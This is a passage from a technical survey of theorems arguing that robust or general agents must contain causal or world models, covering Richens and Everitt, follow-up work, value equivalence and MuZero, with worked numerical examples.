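The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first covers what goes with what, such as how often Y is lit when X is. The second covers interventions, such as how often Y would be lit if someone held X on. The third covers what would have happened if things had been different. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, answers to first-level questions almost never determine the answers to all second-level questions.

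An optimal agent's policies give the answers to some second-level questions (questions about interventions), namely those of the form "Which decision is best after this change?" Theorem 1 shows that these answers determine the answers to all second-level questions about the variables that affect the utility. An observer could also use the recovered model to find the best policy for a different utility.

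The theorem doesn't extend to the third level. Suppose X drives Y, and in one round both lamps were dark. The chance that Y would have been lit if X had been on could be anywhere between 31% and 56%, because the probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20 don't determine the share of rounds in which Y would light up regardless of X.

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns the knowledge needed to answer every question about interventions. A good decision usually requires much less, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that agents need causal models. To bet well on Y, for example, an agent only has to know whether Y's probability is above or below one half. Richens and Everitt had to show that the full model can be recovered from enough decisions of this kind.

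Their result sets a limit on transfer learning, in which a system learns from data in some environments and has to perform in others. Suppose a learner has seen a long record of both lamps, but no interventions. The technician now holds X on and also forces Y on in 20% of rounds. If X drives Y, then Y is lit with probability 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56, and the learner should bet on "lit". If Y drives X, the probability is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44, and it should bet on "dark". However large its neural network, the learner can't tell from the record which machine this is. Either bet has a regret of 0.12 on one of the two machines, and tossing a coin has a regret of 0.06 on both.

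A little more data is sometimes enough to tell the machines apart. When the technician forces Y on and the learner sees only X, X will be lit 60% of the time if Y drives it and 40% of the time otherwise. Computer scientists would call these readings of X unlabelled data from the target domain. Assumptions about the environment can help too. For quantities such as temperatures, researchers sometimes assume that an effect is a certain kind of function of its cause plus independent noise, which can let them infer the direction of causation from the record alone. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but add that the agent can't learn one that its data don't determine.

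Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed an older theory of transfer, transportability theory, which starts from causal knowledge. Given data from the old and new environments and at least part of a causal graph, it shows whether these are enough to determine how well a policy will do in the new environment. The agent at the clinic relied on causal knowledge when it reused its recovery rates in a ward with fewer severe patients. But the theory can't show that an agent needs such knowledge, because it covers only agents that rely on it. Neural networks might exploit many other regularities. Richens and Everitt argue that if an agent adapts well enough, whatever it relies on, its policies will contain the causal model.

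### How much the theorems assume

No real agent copes with every mixture of local interventions. A technician can leave a lamp alone, reverse it, hold it on or hold it off. With 20 lamps that makes 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures of them. The proof needs only some of these, but the agent must respond well when someone fixes every variable except one, and there are about 10 million ways to do that with 20 lamps. Many such interventions would be bizarre in practice, such as setting every symptom of a patient's disease by hand.

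An observer can learn less from an agent that adapts to fewer shifts. If the agent at the machine adapted only to changes in Y, an observer could recover the 0.3 but would learn nothing about X. Richens and Everitt expect agents with limited robustness to still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

When the agent can see some of the variables, the proof also uses shifts that hide them from it. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but it differs from the others because it changes what the agent knows and leaves the environment as it was. An agent could adapt to any change to the lamps and still bet badly when it can't see X.

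Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. They argue that this strengthens their result, because an agent that adapts without being told has a harder task and must know at least as much. That is true if the agent acts at once. But an agent that isn't told will often have to watch or experiment to find out, and then the environment supplies some of the information. Imagine an agent that knows nothing about the machine and learns how to bet by trial and error after each change. With enough practice, it would switch at 0.286, or at 0.091 with X held on, and an observer could recover the wiring from its bets. Yet it would start each round of practice with no model of the machine. Richens and Everitt therefore limit their conclusion about what an agent has learned to agents that adapt without retraining.

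An agent that doesn't know what has changed can combine its causal model with what it observes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a joint belief about the state of the environment and the shift. Suppose the agent thinks the technician is equally likely to be forcing Y on in half of all rounds or in none. It estimates the probability that Y will light up at 0.475 and bets on "dark". If Y then lights up, the agent considers interference more likely, raises its estimate for the next round to 0.54, and bets on "lit". The paper proves that the best achievable value as a function of this joint belief still has the shape that standard planning methods for hidden states depend on.

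The observer must also know the agent's utility function. Suppose a correct bet on "lit" pays 2 and a correct bet on "dark" pays 1. The agent should switch when Y's probability of being lit reaches one third, at q = 0.048. An observer who thought both bets paid the same would put Y's natural probability at 0.475 instead of 0.3. In this example, she could check the payoffs first by having the technician set Y in every round. If the agent switches when Y is lit in a third of the rounds, a win on "lit" must be worth twice a win on "dark". For the general case, Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function.

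The hardest assumption to test may be that someone has already picked out the right variables. The technician knows that the machine has two lamps and can set each separately. A robot with a camera gets a grid of pixels, and neither the robot nor the observer starts with a list of the things in the picture that can cause one another. Kori and Russo (2026) warn in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* against assuming in advance that the right variables and mechanisms are available.

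They propose asking separately which parts of a causal world model the data determine, and how much two models can differ before the difference matters. For example, two models of a table with a red and a blue block may store the blocks in opposite order and still make the same predictions. Richens and Everitt's theorems address one part of this problem, the causal links and probabilities among variables the observer has already listed.

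### When the agent's actions change the environment

Most tasks in robotics and reinforcement learning are mediated, meaning the decision affects utility by changing the state of the environment, as when a robot pushes a door open. Richens and Everitt excluded mediated tasks but expected their theorems to extend to them, because they thought the exclusion mainly simplified the proofs.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that an agent that adapts to domain shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, even if its actions change that environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting the model from the agent's optimal policies.

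In one example, an agent controls a garden sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its utility is higher if the grass is wet but lower if it uses the sprinkler. The sprinkler wets the grass, so the agent's decision affects its utility both directly and through the environment.

The algorithm deals with this by fixing the variables through which the decision acts. Suppose the button for betting on "lit" is wired to lamp X, and X drives Y. If the technician holds X on, the button no longer affects either lamp. The agent then faces an ordinary bet again, on a lamp that lights up 45% of the time, and it switches at 0.091 as before. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through an example with this structure.

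The hard part is finding out what the button does to X. In a workshop version of the work, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows this. She must know the direct causes and direct effects of the decision, the other direct causes of those effects, and all the arrows among these variables. She must also know the probabilities that govern the decision's direct effects. On a strict reading, she therefore starts with the whole graph in the sprinkler example and has only the probabilities for the month and the rain left to discover. The workshop version also requires that no decision is best for every combination of values of the utility's other direct causes, which is stricter than domain dependence when the task is mediated.

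The lamps show why an observer needs some help of this sort. Compare two machines in which X drives Y as before:

- On the unwired machine, X lights up 40% of the time whatever the agent does. A bet on "lit" wins 30% of the time, and a bet on "dark" wins 70% of the time.
- On the wired machine, X lights up 80% of the time if the agent bets on "lit" and never if it bets on "dark". A bet on "lit" now wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of the time, and a bet on "dark" wins 80% of the time.

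"Dark" is ahead by 0.4 on both machines, so the agent switches at 0.286 on both. Holding X fixed doesn't separate the machines, because it removes the only difference between them. Neither does reversing X, because the gap between the bets depends only on the sum of X's probabilities under the two bets, which is 0.8 on both machines. No other local intervention on the lamps separates them, and no mixture does either. A perfectly adaptable agent would therefore place the same bets on both machines, and no observer could tell from those bets whether the button affects X. So besides simplifying the proof, the condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes cases like this one, where some causal relations may not be recoverable even from perfect behaviour.

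Under these assumptions, the approach also works when several agents share an environment. The observer gives every agent but one a fixed policy, treats their decisions as ordinary variables, and recovers the model from the remaining agent's behaviour. She can then use the model to work out optimal policies for the others. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to tasks with many steps and hidden states. In every case, the algorithm requires exactly optimal policies. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), an early short version of this work, describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

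In the case of the robot at the door, the workshop version assumes the observer already knows the 0.35 chance that a push works, because the door's opening is a direct effect of the robot's action. The observer could then learn from the robot's behaviour about causes further back, such as whether damp weather makes the latch stick. But a world model consists largely of probabilities like the 0.35, so an argument that competence requires a world model has to recover the effects of the agent's own actions.

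## The case that pursuing many long goals requires a predictive model

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, recovers probabilities like the 0.35 by varying the agent's goal while keeping the environment fixed. It proves that if an agent does well enough at every goal up to a certain length, an observer can work out the environment's transition function from the agent's choices. The observer must know which states and actions exist and be able to give the agent goals, but needs to see only the agent's first action for each goal.

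### Goals made of "now", "next" and "eventually"

The theorem applies to controlled Markov processes like the door with its spring, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and may take its whole history into account, but it doesn't choose at random. (Later work deals with random choices and hidden states.)

A simple goal specifies which states or actions are acceptable and whether one must occur now, at the next step or eventually. These three time terms come from linear temporal logic, a formal language engineers use to write instructions and safety requirements for machines. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, and a goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger can follow either of two sequences, each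 of depth three.

In a sequence, the agent gets only one chance at a "next" sub-goal. Suppose a robot's goal is "eventually push the shut door, and next have it open". If the first push fails, the robot has failed, even if a second push would work. Without this rule, the robot could keep pushing until the door opened, and its success would not depend on how often pushes work.

The agent's probability of success on every goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − d times the best achievable. The number d, which Richens and colleagues call the failure rate, is the upper limit on the agent's relative regret.

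### Finding a probability from first actions

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that a push opens the door. She picks a number of pushes, N, and a threshold, k, and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Wait now, then push the shut door N times, with at most k of the pushes opening it.
- Push now, then push the shut door another N times, with more than k of these pushes opening it.

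The first action only commits the robot to one of the alternatives and does not count towards the N pushes. Any other first action fails the goal.

After that, the robot has no important decisions left. It has to keep returning to the shut door and pushing. It can always do this, because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. Nothing it does affects how many of the pushes work, so the probability of exactly r successes is the binomial probability

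N!/(r!(N − r)!) × pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

The best first action commits the robot to the more likely alternative. For p = 0.35 and N = 20, the probabilities near the middle are as follows.

| Threshold k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Push |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Push |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Wait |

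The observer raises k from zero and notes the value at which the robot first waits. An optimal robot first waits at k = 7, so she estimates p as 7/20, or 0.35.

The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any p between about 0.33 and 0.38. With 100 pushes in the goal, such a range would be only about 0.01 wide.

The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole transition function. She can save time by starting with a middle value of k and halving the remaining range after each answer, so she needs about five goals per probability when N is 20.

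### How accurate the recovered model is

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives are about equally likely. The wrong choice has a relative regret of 0.29 at k = 6 and 0.34 at k = 7, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.28 or less must still switch at exactly 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.30 to 0.40.

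The general bound on the error follows from three steps. Let X be the number of successful pushes.

1. A robot that waits at threshold k shows that P(X ≤ k) is at least 1 − d times P(X > k). These two probabilities add up to 1, so P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − d)/(2 − d). If the robot pushed at threshold k − 1, the same limit applies to P(X ≥ k).
2. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). The same is true below the mean.
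3. So if the robot switches t standard deviations from the mean, (1 − d)/(2 − d) is at most 1/(1 + t²). This rearranges to t² ≤ 1/(1 − d).

X has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing by N shows that the estimate k/N is within √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − d))) of p.

The number of pushes is not the same as the depth of the goal. The first action is one sub-goal, and each push adds two, since the robot has to push the shut door and then get the right result. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and in terms of depth the bound is

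error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − d))).

For an optimal robot and 20 pushes, the depth is 41 and the bound is 0.107. The actual error is much smaller, about 0.03 at most. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, and a binomial distribution has much less probability far from its mean than some of those do.

Richens and colleagues therefore also give an asymptotic result, for small d and large n. The binomial distribution is then close to a bell curve, and the error has two parts. The part caused by the robot's failures shrinks like d/√n, and the part caused mainly by k having to be a whole number shrinks like 1/n. With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the first part is about 0.003 and the second about 0.01, while the general bound is 0.05.

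The general bound is useful because it holds for any failure rate below 1. Even a robot with only a tenth of the best success rate must switch near the right place if the goals are deep enough, because far from there one alternative has almost no chance of succeeding. About 900 pushes would determine p to within 0.05.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general bound that shrinks like 1/n for an agent that never falls short. Its goals offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With 20 pushes, an optimal robot prefers seven successes to either six or eight, so p must be between 7/21 and 8/21. However, these goals are less tolerant of an imperfect robot. Exactly six successes has a probability of 0.171 and exactly seven has 0.184, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could choose either. For this robot, the part of the bound that comes from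 failures stays at about 0.03 however deep the goals are, so the 2025 bound is tighter for deep enough goals. The procedure also checks the robot's choices against the true probability before accepting an estimate, so an observer must already know that probability or have a good independent estimate of it.

### Goals that put no limits on a probability

The argument does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, where an immediate goal is to be in one of a given set of states at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, we can't infer any limits on any single transition probability from its policy.

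Suppose the robot can push the door or kick it, and it pushes whenever the goal is to have the door open at the next step. We can infer that pushing works at least as often as kicking, but not how often either works. Pushing might work 35% of the time and kicking 30%, both might work 90% of the time, or neither might ever work. The proof uses environments where all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals and the agent's behaviour is compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1.

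In the door-and-hatch example, an observer could recover the 0.35 from the robot's choices, even though the robot had only a single attempt, because the engineers could set the hatch to any probability and the observer knew each setting. In a fixed environment, an immediate goal lets her compare one unknown probability only with another. In the longer goals, both alternatives depend on the same unknown probability, and the threshold k takes the place of the hatch's setting.

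Even a single push is informative if the robot first has to bet on whether the push will succeed. If the robot bets on failure, p is at most one half. This goal has a depth of only three. An immediate goal can't include such a bet, because the robot would have to place it with the same action that is being tested.

Success at some very long goals, however, shows only that p isn't zero. Suppose the robot has to open the door and let it shut fifty times, with no limit on the number of pushes. This goal has a depth of 100, but the robot can keep pushing until it succeeds. Even a robot that moves at random will, with probability 1, achieve any goal made up only of "eventually" sub-goals, because it will sooner or later visit every state and try every action there. So an agent needs an accurate model only for goals that limit its attempts, as those with "next" sub-goals do.

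### An experiment with agents that break the assumption

Real agents are unlikely to meet a standard that rules out even one bad failure. Lu and colleagues prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that ignores its history will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. One reason is that shortfalls compound across steps. A robot that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on one step achieves only about 12% of the best possible rate on a goal that requires twenty independent repetitions of that step.

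Richens and colleagues tested whether an observer could recover a model even from agents that fail some goals completely. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

The observer used a simpler kind of goal, in which the robot bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. For the door, she might compare ten failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.65¹⁰ = 0.0135, with k successes in a row. Four successes have a probability of 0.0150 and five have 0.0053, so an optimal robot stops betting on successes at k = 5. This switch places p between 0.346 and 0.382. She then estimates p by solving p⁴·⁵ = (1 − p)¹⁰, which gives 0.365.

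The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows.

| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every group included goals on which the agents had the maximum relative regret of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience. Agents with more experience could also pursue deeper goals at the same average regret, and the error in the recovered models fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

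The errors hardly shrink beyond depth 50, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from its experience and chose its first action by calculating which run was more likely. The observer saw only the resulting choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent with model-free training would acquire a model.

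### Model, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues present their result as addressing the missing problem in a set of three. Each problem is to find the model, the goal or the policy when the other two are known.

| Problem | What we know | What we want to find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Model and policy | Goal |
| Model recovery | Goal and policy | Model |

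Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Suppose we know that the door opens on 35% of attempts and the hatch on 50%. Each has a prize behind it, and the robot has one attempt. If it picks the door, it must value the prize there at least 0.5/0.35, or about 1.43, times as highly as the prize behind the hatch.

This is only a lower limit, since a robot that valued the first prize ten times as highly would also pick the door. To find the ratio, we would have to vary the hatch's probability and see at what value the robot switches. In general, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine an agent's rewards only from its optimal policies in several environments. Recovering an agent's model similarly requires its policies for several goals, because each choice shows only which of two alternatives is more likely to succeed.

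If we know neither a robot's model nor its goal, we usually can't recover either from its behaviour. A robot that picks the door might prefer the prize behind it or know that the door opens more easily. The observer at the door avoids this problem by setting the goals herself, but the robot has to interpret them as she does. If it took "at most k" to mean "fewer than k", it would switch at 8 instead of 7, and she would estimate p at 0.40.

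### New environments demand more causal knowledge than new goals

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the theorem about domain shifts and the theorem about goals as parallel results, but Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals does.

In the earlier example of the door with a latch inside and a lamp beside it, even a perfect transition function doesn't show which of the two drives the other. A robot with that function can still plan for any goal, such as waiting for a green lamp and then opening the door, so no amount of success at such goals can show that it knows the causal direction.

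Now the electrician wires the lamp to stay green, and the robot gets one attempt at either the door or a hatch that opens half the time. If the latch drives the lamp, the door opens 35% of the time, so the robot should try the hatch. If the lamp drives the latch, the door opens 83% of the time, so the robot should try the door. A robot that was perfect at every goal in the original environment has no basis for choosing between the door and the hatch.

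The recovered transition function contains some causal knowledge, since it describes what happens when the agent itself chooses an action. But Nayebi proves that even an exact transition function is not enough in general to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a robot may know how often pushes and kicks open a door. After a push fails, it still can't tell how likely a kick at that moment would have been to work, because kicks might work exactly when pushes fail, or the two might always succeed and fail together.

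Adapting to new environments takes knowledge that pursuing new goals does not, but the theorem about domain shifts doesn't include the theorem about goals. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so the causal model they recover doesn't cover how pushing the door affects it. An agent would need both kinds of knowledge to pursue every goal in every altered environment.

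### Do the goals assume what the theorem is meant to prove?

The goals in the proof are almost direct questions about probabilities. A robot only needs to know whether p is below about 0.38 to choose between "at most 7 of 20 pushes" and "more than 7". If general competence includes being able to answer every such question, it is not surprising that a generally competent agent has the answers.

A remark by Cifuentes strengthens this objection. In extending the proof to hidden states, Cifuentes shows that the agent can move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible. This random policy ignores what the agent observes, so it works just as well when nothing is hidden. The goals therefore depend on nothing about the world except the one probability, and they test only whether the agent can pick the more likely alternative at the start.

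Richens and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal up to depth n, because the proof uses only a small subset of them. Nayebi puts the size of this subset at roughly the number of attempts times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 attempts, five actions and 20 states, this is about 40,000 goals, a tiny fraction of all goals of the same depth.

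This weakens the assumption about competence and so strengthens the theorem, but it doesn't answer the objection. In one way it makes the objection stronger, because if success at the probe goals is enough, the agent's success at all other goals contributes nothing to the proof. The theorem would not apply to an agent that was excellent at everything except the probe goals.

They also suggest that many other sets of goals would work, such as the bets on runs in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. These are much simpler than a goal like "at most 7 of 20 or more than 7", which covers more than a million possible orders of success and failure. The number of goals with only two alternatives also grows far more slowly with depth, and the error in the recovered probabilities still shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n.

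But the argument from bets on runs depends heavily on using relative regret. A robot that bets on ten failures in a row instead of four successes in a row lowers its chance of achieving its goal from 1.50% to 1.35%. Its relative regret is 0.10, but its absolute regret is only 0.0015, which its designers might never notice. Goals that count successes don't have this weakness, because one of their two alternatives always has a probability of at least one half.

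The case would be more persuasive if the goals people actually set were enough to recover a model. People rarely set goals such as having a door stay shut on thirteen pushes out of twenty. Suppose a robot only gets goals that call for success, such as opening the door twice in a row or the hatch three times in a row, and can choose which to attempt. If the door opens with probability 0.35 and the hatch with probability 0.5, an optimal robot makes the same choices as it would if the probabilities were 0.35² = 0.1225 and 0.5² = 0.25, because squaring both probabilities never changes which run is more likely. So the robot's choices can't determine either probability, however long the goals are.

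A small change to the goals distinguishes these two cases. The robot now chooses between opening the door at least once in two pushes and opening the hatch on a single attempt. With the original probabilities, the door is the better choice, with a 0.58 chance of success against 0.50 for the hatch. With the squared probabilities, the hatch is better, at 0.25 against 0.23. The goals only need to limit the number of attempts, as a small battery or a deadline would, and nobody has to want a failure. Richens and colleagues mention that an animal might not get repeated attempts because of the risk of death.

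The theorem isn't circular, but its conclusion is narrower than "general agents need world models" suggests. An agent needs accurate probabilities if it has to choose well among plans under enough different limits on the number of attempts. If it can always try again without loss, or if its options differ so much that a rough estimate is enough to choose between them, the theorem gives no reason to expect an accurate model.

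### Is there a "model-free path" to general agents?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that any agent trained to handle a wide enough range of long goals must learn a world model. They think this removes a main motivation for model-free methods, which is to avoid the difficulty of modelling the environment.

The theorem applies to a finished policy and places no conditions on how it arose. Suppose a Q-learner practises the goals with 20 pushes and receives a reward of 1 for each success, with no discount for delay. It keeps separate estimates for each goal. At k = 6, its estimates for waiting and pushing first will approach 0.417 and 0.583, and at k = 7 they will approach 0.601 and 0.399. It never estimates the probability that a single push works, but it will still switch at 7, and the observer will recover that probability, 0.35.

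So there is a model-free path in the usual sense of the term, at least for an agent that can practise every goal. The theorem rules out a general agent whose policy lacks the information in a model. The policy may contain this information without the agent planning with it, so "contain", in the other version of the paper's title, describes the result more accurately than "need".

Learning a model explicitly may still have a practical advantage. In an environment the size of the experiment's, the Q-learner would have to practise about 40,000 separate goals, while an agent with a transition function could calculate its first action for each of them without practice. An agent that copes with unfamiliar goals at the first attempt must exploit something the goals have in common, and the transition function is an obvious candidate. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the theorem doesn't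 show that a network has to store the information as an explicit model.

The theorem does limit how much experience any training method can save. Estimating p to within 0.01 takes roughly 9,000 pushes, as it did for the robot that counted outcomes. If a model-free method could reliably produce a policy that determined p as accurately from 500 pushes, an observer could train a robot that way and read p from its choices, getting a more accurate estimate than 500 pushes allow. No such method can exist, so model-free training still needs enough data to determine the model, even if it never represents the model explicitly.

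Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it, and that no one can guarantee success at long goals where such a model can't be learned. These conclusions apply to agents that have to do well immediately. A robot allowed to practise on an unfamiliar door first can collect the data it lacks, and Richens and colleagues accept that some learning during use will be necessary.

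They also see a benefit for safety. If a capable agent knows more about its environment than its supervisors do, the supervisors could in principle extract a model from its choices and use it to check the agent's plans. They would need a list of the environment's states and an agent that accepts arbitrary goals in the formal language. Some recent agents accept such goals, but listing the states of a hospital or a city is much harder than listing those of a door.

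## The case that only the parts a task depends on need to be modelled

A robot that takes meals to hospital wards doesn't need to know how the X-ray machine works. Several researchers argue that a competent agent in a large environment needs only a partial model, fitted to its tasks. Some let the agent ignore actions and places that its tasks never involve, but expect accurate predictions everywhere else. Others let it be wrong even about actions it takes every day, as long as its mistakes don't change how good those actions seem.

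### Wrong probabilities with the right values

Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it to model what matters for planning. One basic step in planning takes a policy π and an estimate v(s') of the value of each state, and computes a new value for state s:

Σ π(a|s) [R(s,a) + g Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')],

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this formula gives the same results with either model for every policy and function in the set.

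Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building where a faulty lift stops at a random floor. The robot earns 2 coins for a delivery to floor 1, 5 for floor 2 and 8 for floor 3. If it takes the stairs instead, its weak battery gets it to floor 3 only 20% of the time, and otherwise it stops at floor 1. The robot's model is right about the stairs, but wrongly predicts that the lift always stops at floor 2.

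| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, in reality | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| Lift, in the model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Stairs, in both | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

All three of the model's probabilities for the lift are wrong, with an L1 error of 1.4 out of a possible 2. But it gives the right value for the lift, because it leaves out equal chances of a bad floor and a good one, which cancel out. The robot correctly takes the lift and loses nothing by planning with this model.

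Now someone on floor 3 needs medicine, and only a delivery to that floor counts. The lift succeeds 35% of the time and the stairs 20%. In the model, the lift never reaches floor 3, so the robot takes the stairs. Its absolute regret is 0.15 and its relative regret is 0.43.

The old goal constrained the model only partly. A model gives the right expected number of coins whenever it has the lift stop at floors 1 and 3 equally often, whether that is never, 35% of the time each or 50% each. Only the true model also gives the right chance of reaching floor 3. Grimm proves that adding policies and value functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that if we keep adding them, only the true model is left. Adding a value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't shrink the set. For instance, any model that gives the right expected number of coins also gives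 the right average floor, because the payment rises by the same amount from each floor to the next.

The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of goals. Values under a single deterministic policy depend on only one action in each state. With 20 states and five actions, the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. Of these, 1,520 describe actions that the policy never takes, so adding more value functions for that policy would reveal nothing about them.

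Grimm also proves that the usual way of fitting a model, by making the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss an available value-equivalent model. Suppose the robot can store only one floor as the lift's most common stop, and must assume that the lift stops there 90% of the time and at each other floor 5% of the time. Floors 1 and 3 each account for 35% of past trips and floor 2 for 30%, so floors 1 and 3 tie for the best fit. If the robot picks floor 1, it values the lift at 2.45 coins, takes the stairs and loses 1.8 coins per delivery on average. If it had picked floor 2, it would have valued the lift correctly, at 5 coins.

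Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, consider the weaker requirement that the model give the right long-run value for each policy in a set. It doesn't have to get each step of the calculation right for arbitrary value functions. If the set contains every deterministic policy, the model ranks them all correctly, which is enough to find the best one.

### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the actual rules of a game, but MuZero had to learn a model to do this. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results up to that time on Atari video games.

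MuZero uses three networks, the first of which turns the current position into a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and a possible action, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. The third uses any such list to estimate how valuable the position is and which actions are promising. MuZero looks ahead several moves by applying the second network repeatedly.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played and runs its model through the same actions. It then adjusts its networks so that the predicted rewards more closely match the rewards it received, the predicted values match the rewards over the next several steps plus a later estimate from its own search, and the suggested actions match those its search examined most often. Nothing in this training requires the model's internal state to describe the board or the screen, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't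 help with these predictions. According to Grimm and colleagues, this training can be understood as reducing an upper limit on how far the model is from proper value equivalence. They used this connection to modify MuZero and improved its performance.

But MuZero trains only on games it has played, so its model could be accurate for policies like its own and wrong for others. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this on a pole-balancing task, a moon-landing task and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, then compared the total rewards the models predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies would actually earn. The predictions became less accurate as the policies departed from the one that had collected the data. This limited how far the agent could improve its policy by planning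 with the model.

MuZero still played much better with planning than when it followed its network's suggested actions directly. Some of this improvement may come from the value estimates at the end of each look-ahead, which don't depend on the model alone. He and colleagues also point to how MuZero searches. At each step of the search, it examines the action with the highest score

Q + c × prior × √(total visits)/(1 + visits),

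where Q is the action's estimated value, "prior" is how strongly the network suggests the action, "visits" is how often the search has already tried it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried action A 20 times and action B four times. The model rates B higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the network's suggestions are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The scores are then about 0.76 for A and 0.72 for B, so the search tries A again. This keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, and makes it less likely to exploit the model's errors.

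MuZero's success shows only that an agent can plan well with a model that isn't trained to predict the next state. MuZero's training gives no reason to expect that such a model would also work for a very different policy.

### Testing one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues also hold that an agent need not model everything, but they ask for accurate probabilities where its plans depend on them. They call this a world model "in pieces". An agent might know exactly how a key turns in a lock and be badly wrong about a corridor it never uses. A guarantee that covers every goal would have to cover the corridor too, so they look for a test of how competently the agent handles a single transition.

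Their test is the choice, mentioned in the last section, between exactly r and exactly r + 1 openings in n pushes. The best achievable success rate on such a goal depends only on p, the probability that a push works. The probability of exactly r + 1 openings, divided by that of exactly r, is

(n − r)/(r + 1) × p/(1 − p).

The two alternatives are equally likely when this equals 1. Then p(n − r) = (1 − p)(r + 1), which simplifies to

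p = (r + 1)/(n + 1).

This is why, if a perfect robot prefers seven openings in 20 pushes, p lies between 7/21 and 8/21. The observer takes the midpoint, 7.5/21 or about 0.357, as her estimate. The switch points are 1/(n + 1) apart, so her error for a perfect robot is at most half that.

For an imperfect robot, the limits are wider. If its failure rate is d, its choice of seven over six shows only that seven openings are at least 1 − d times as likely as six. With d = 0.1, the same algebra puts p between 0.310 and 0.406. Lu and colleagues derive a general bound for any d below one half:

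error ≤ [1/(2(n + 1)) + d p(1 − p)]/(1 − 2d).

For p = 0.35 and 20 pushes, this bound is 0.024 when the failure rate d is zero and about 0.058 when d is 0.1. The corresponding bounds from Richens and colleagues are 0.107 and 0.112. When d is 0.1, their bound becomes tighter only after about 270 pushes.

### Which pieces pass

The procedure tests a transition by having the robot choose for each r and working out the limits that these choices place on p. The transition passes if the true p satisfies all of them.

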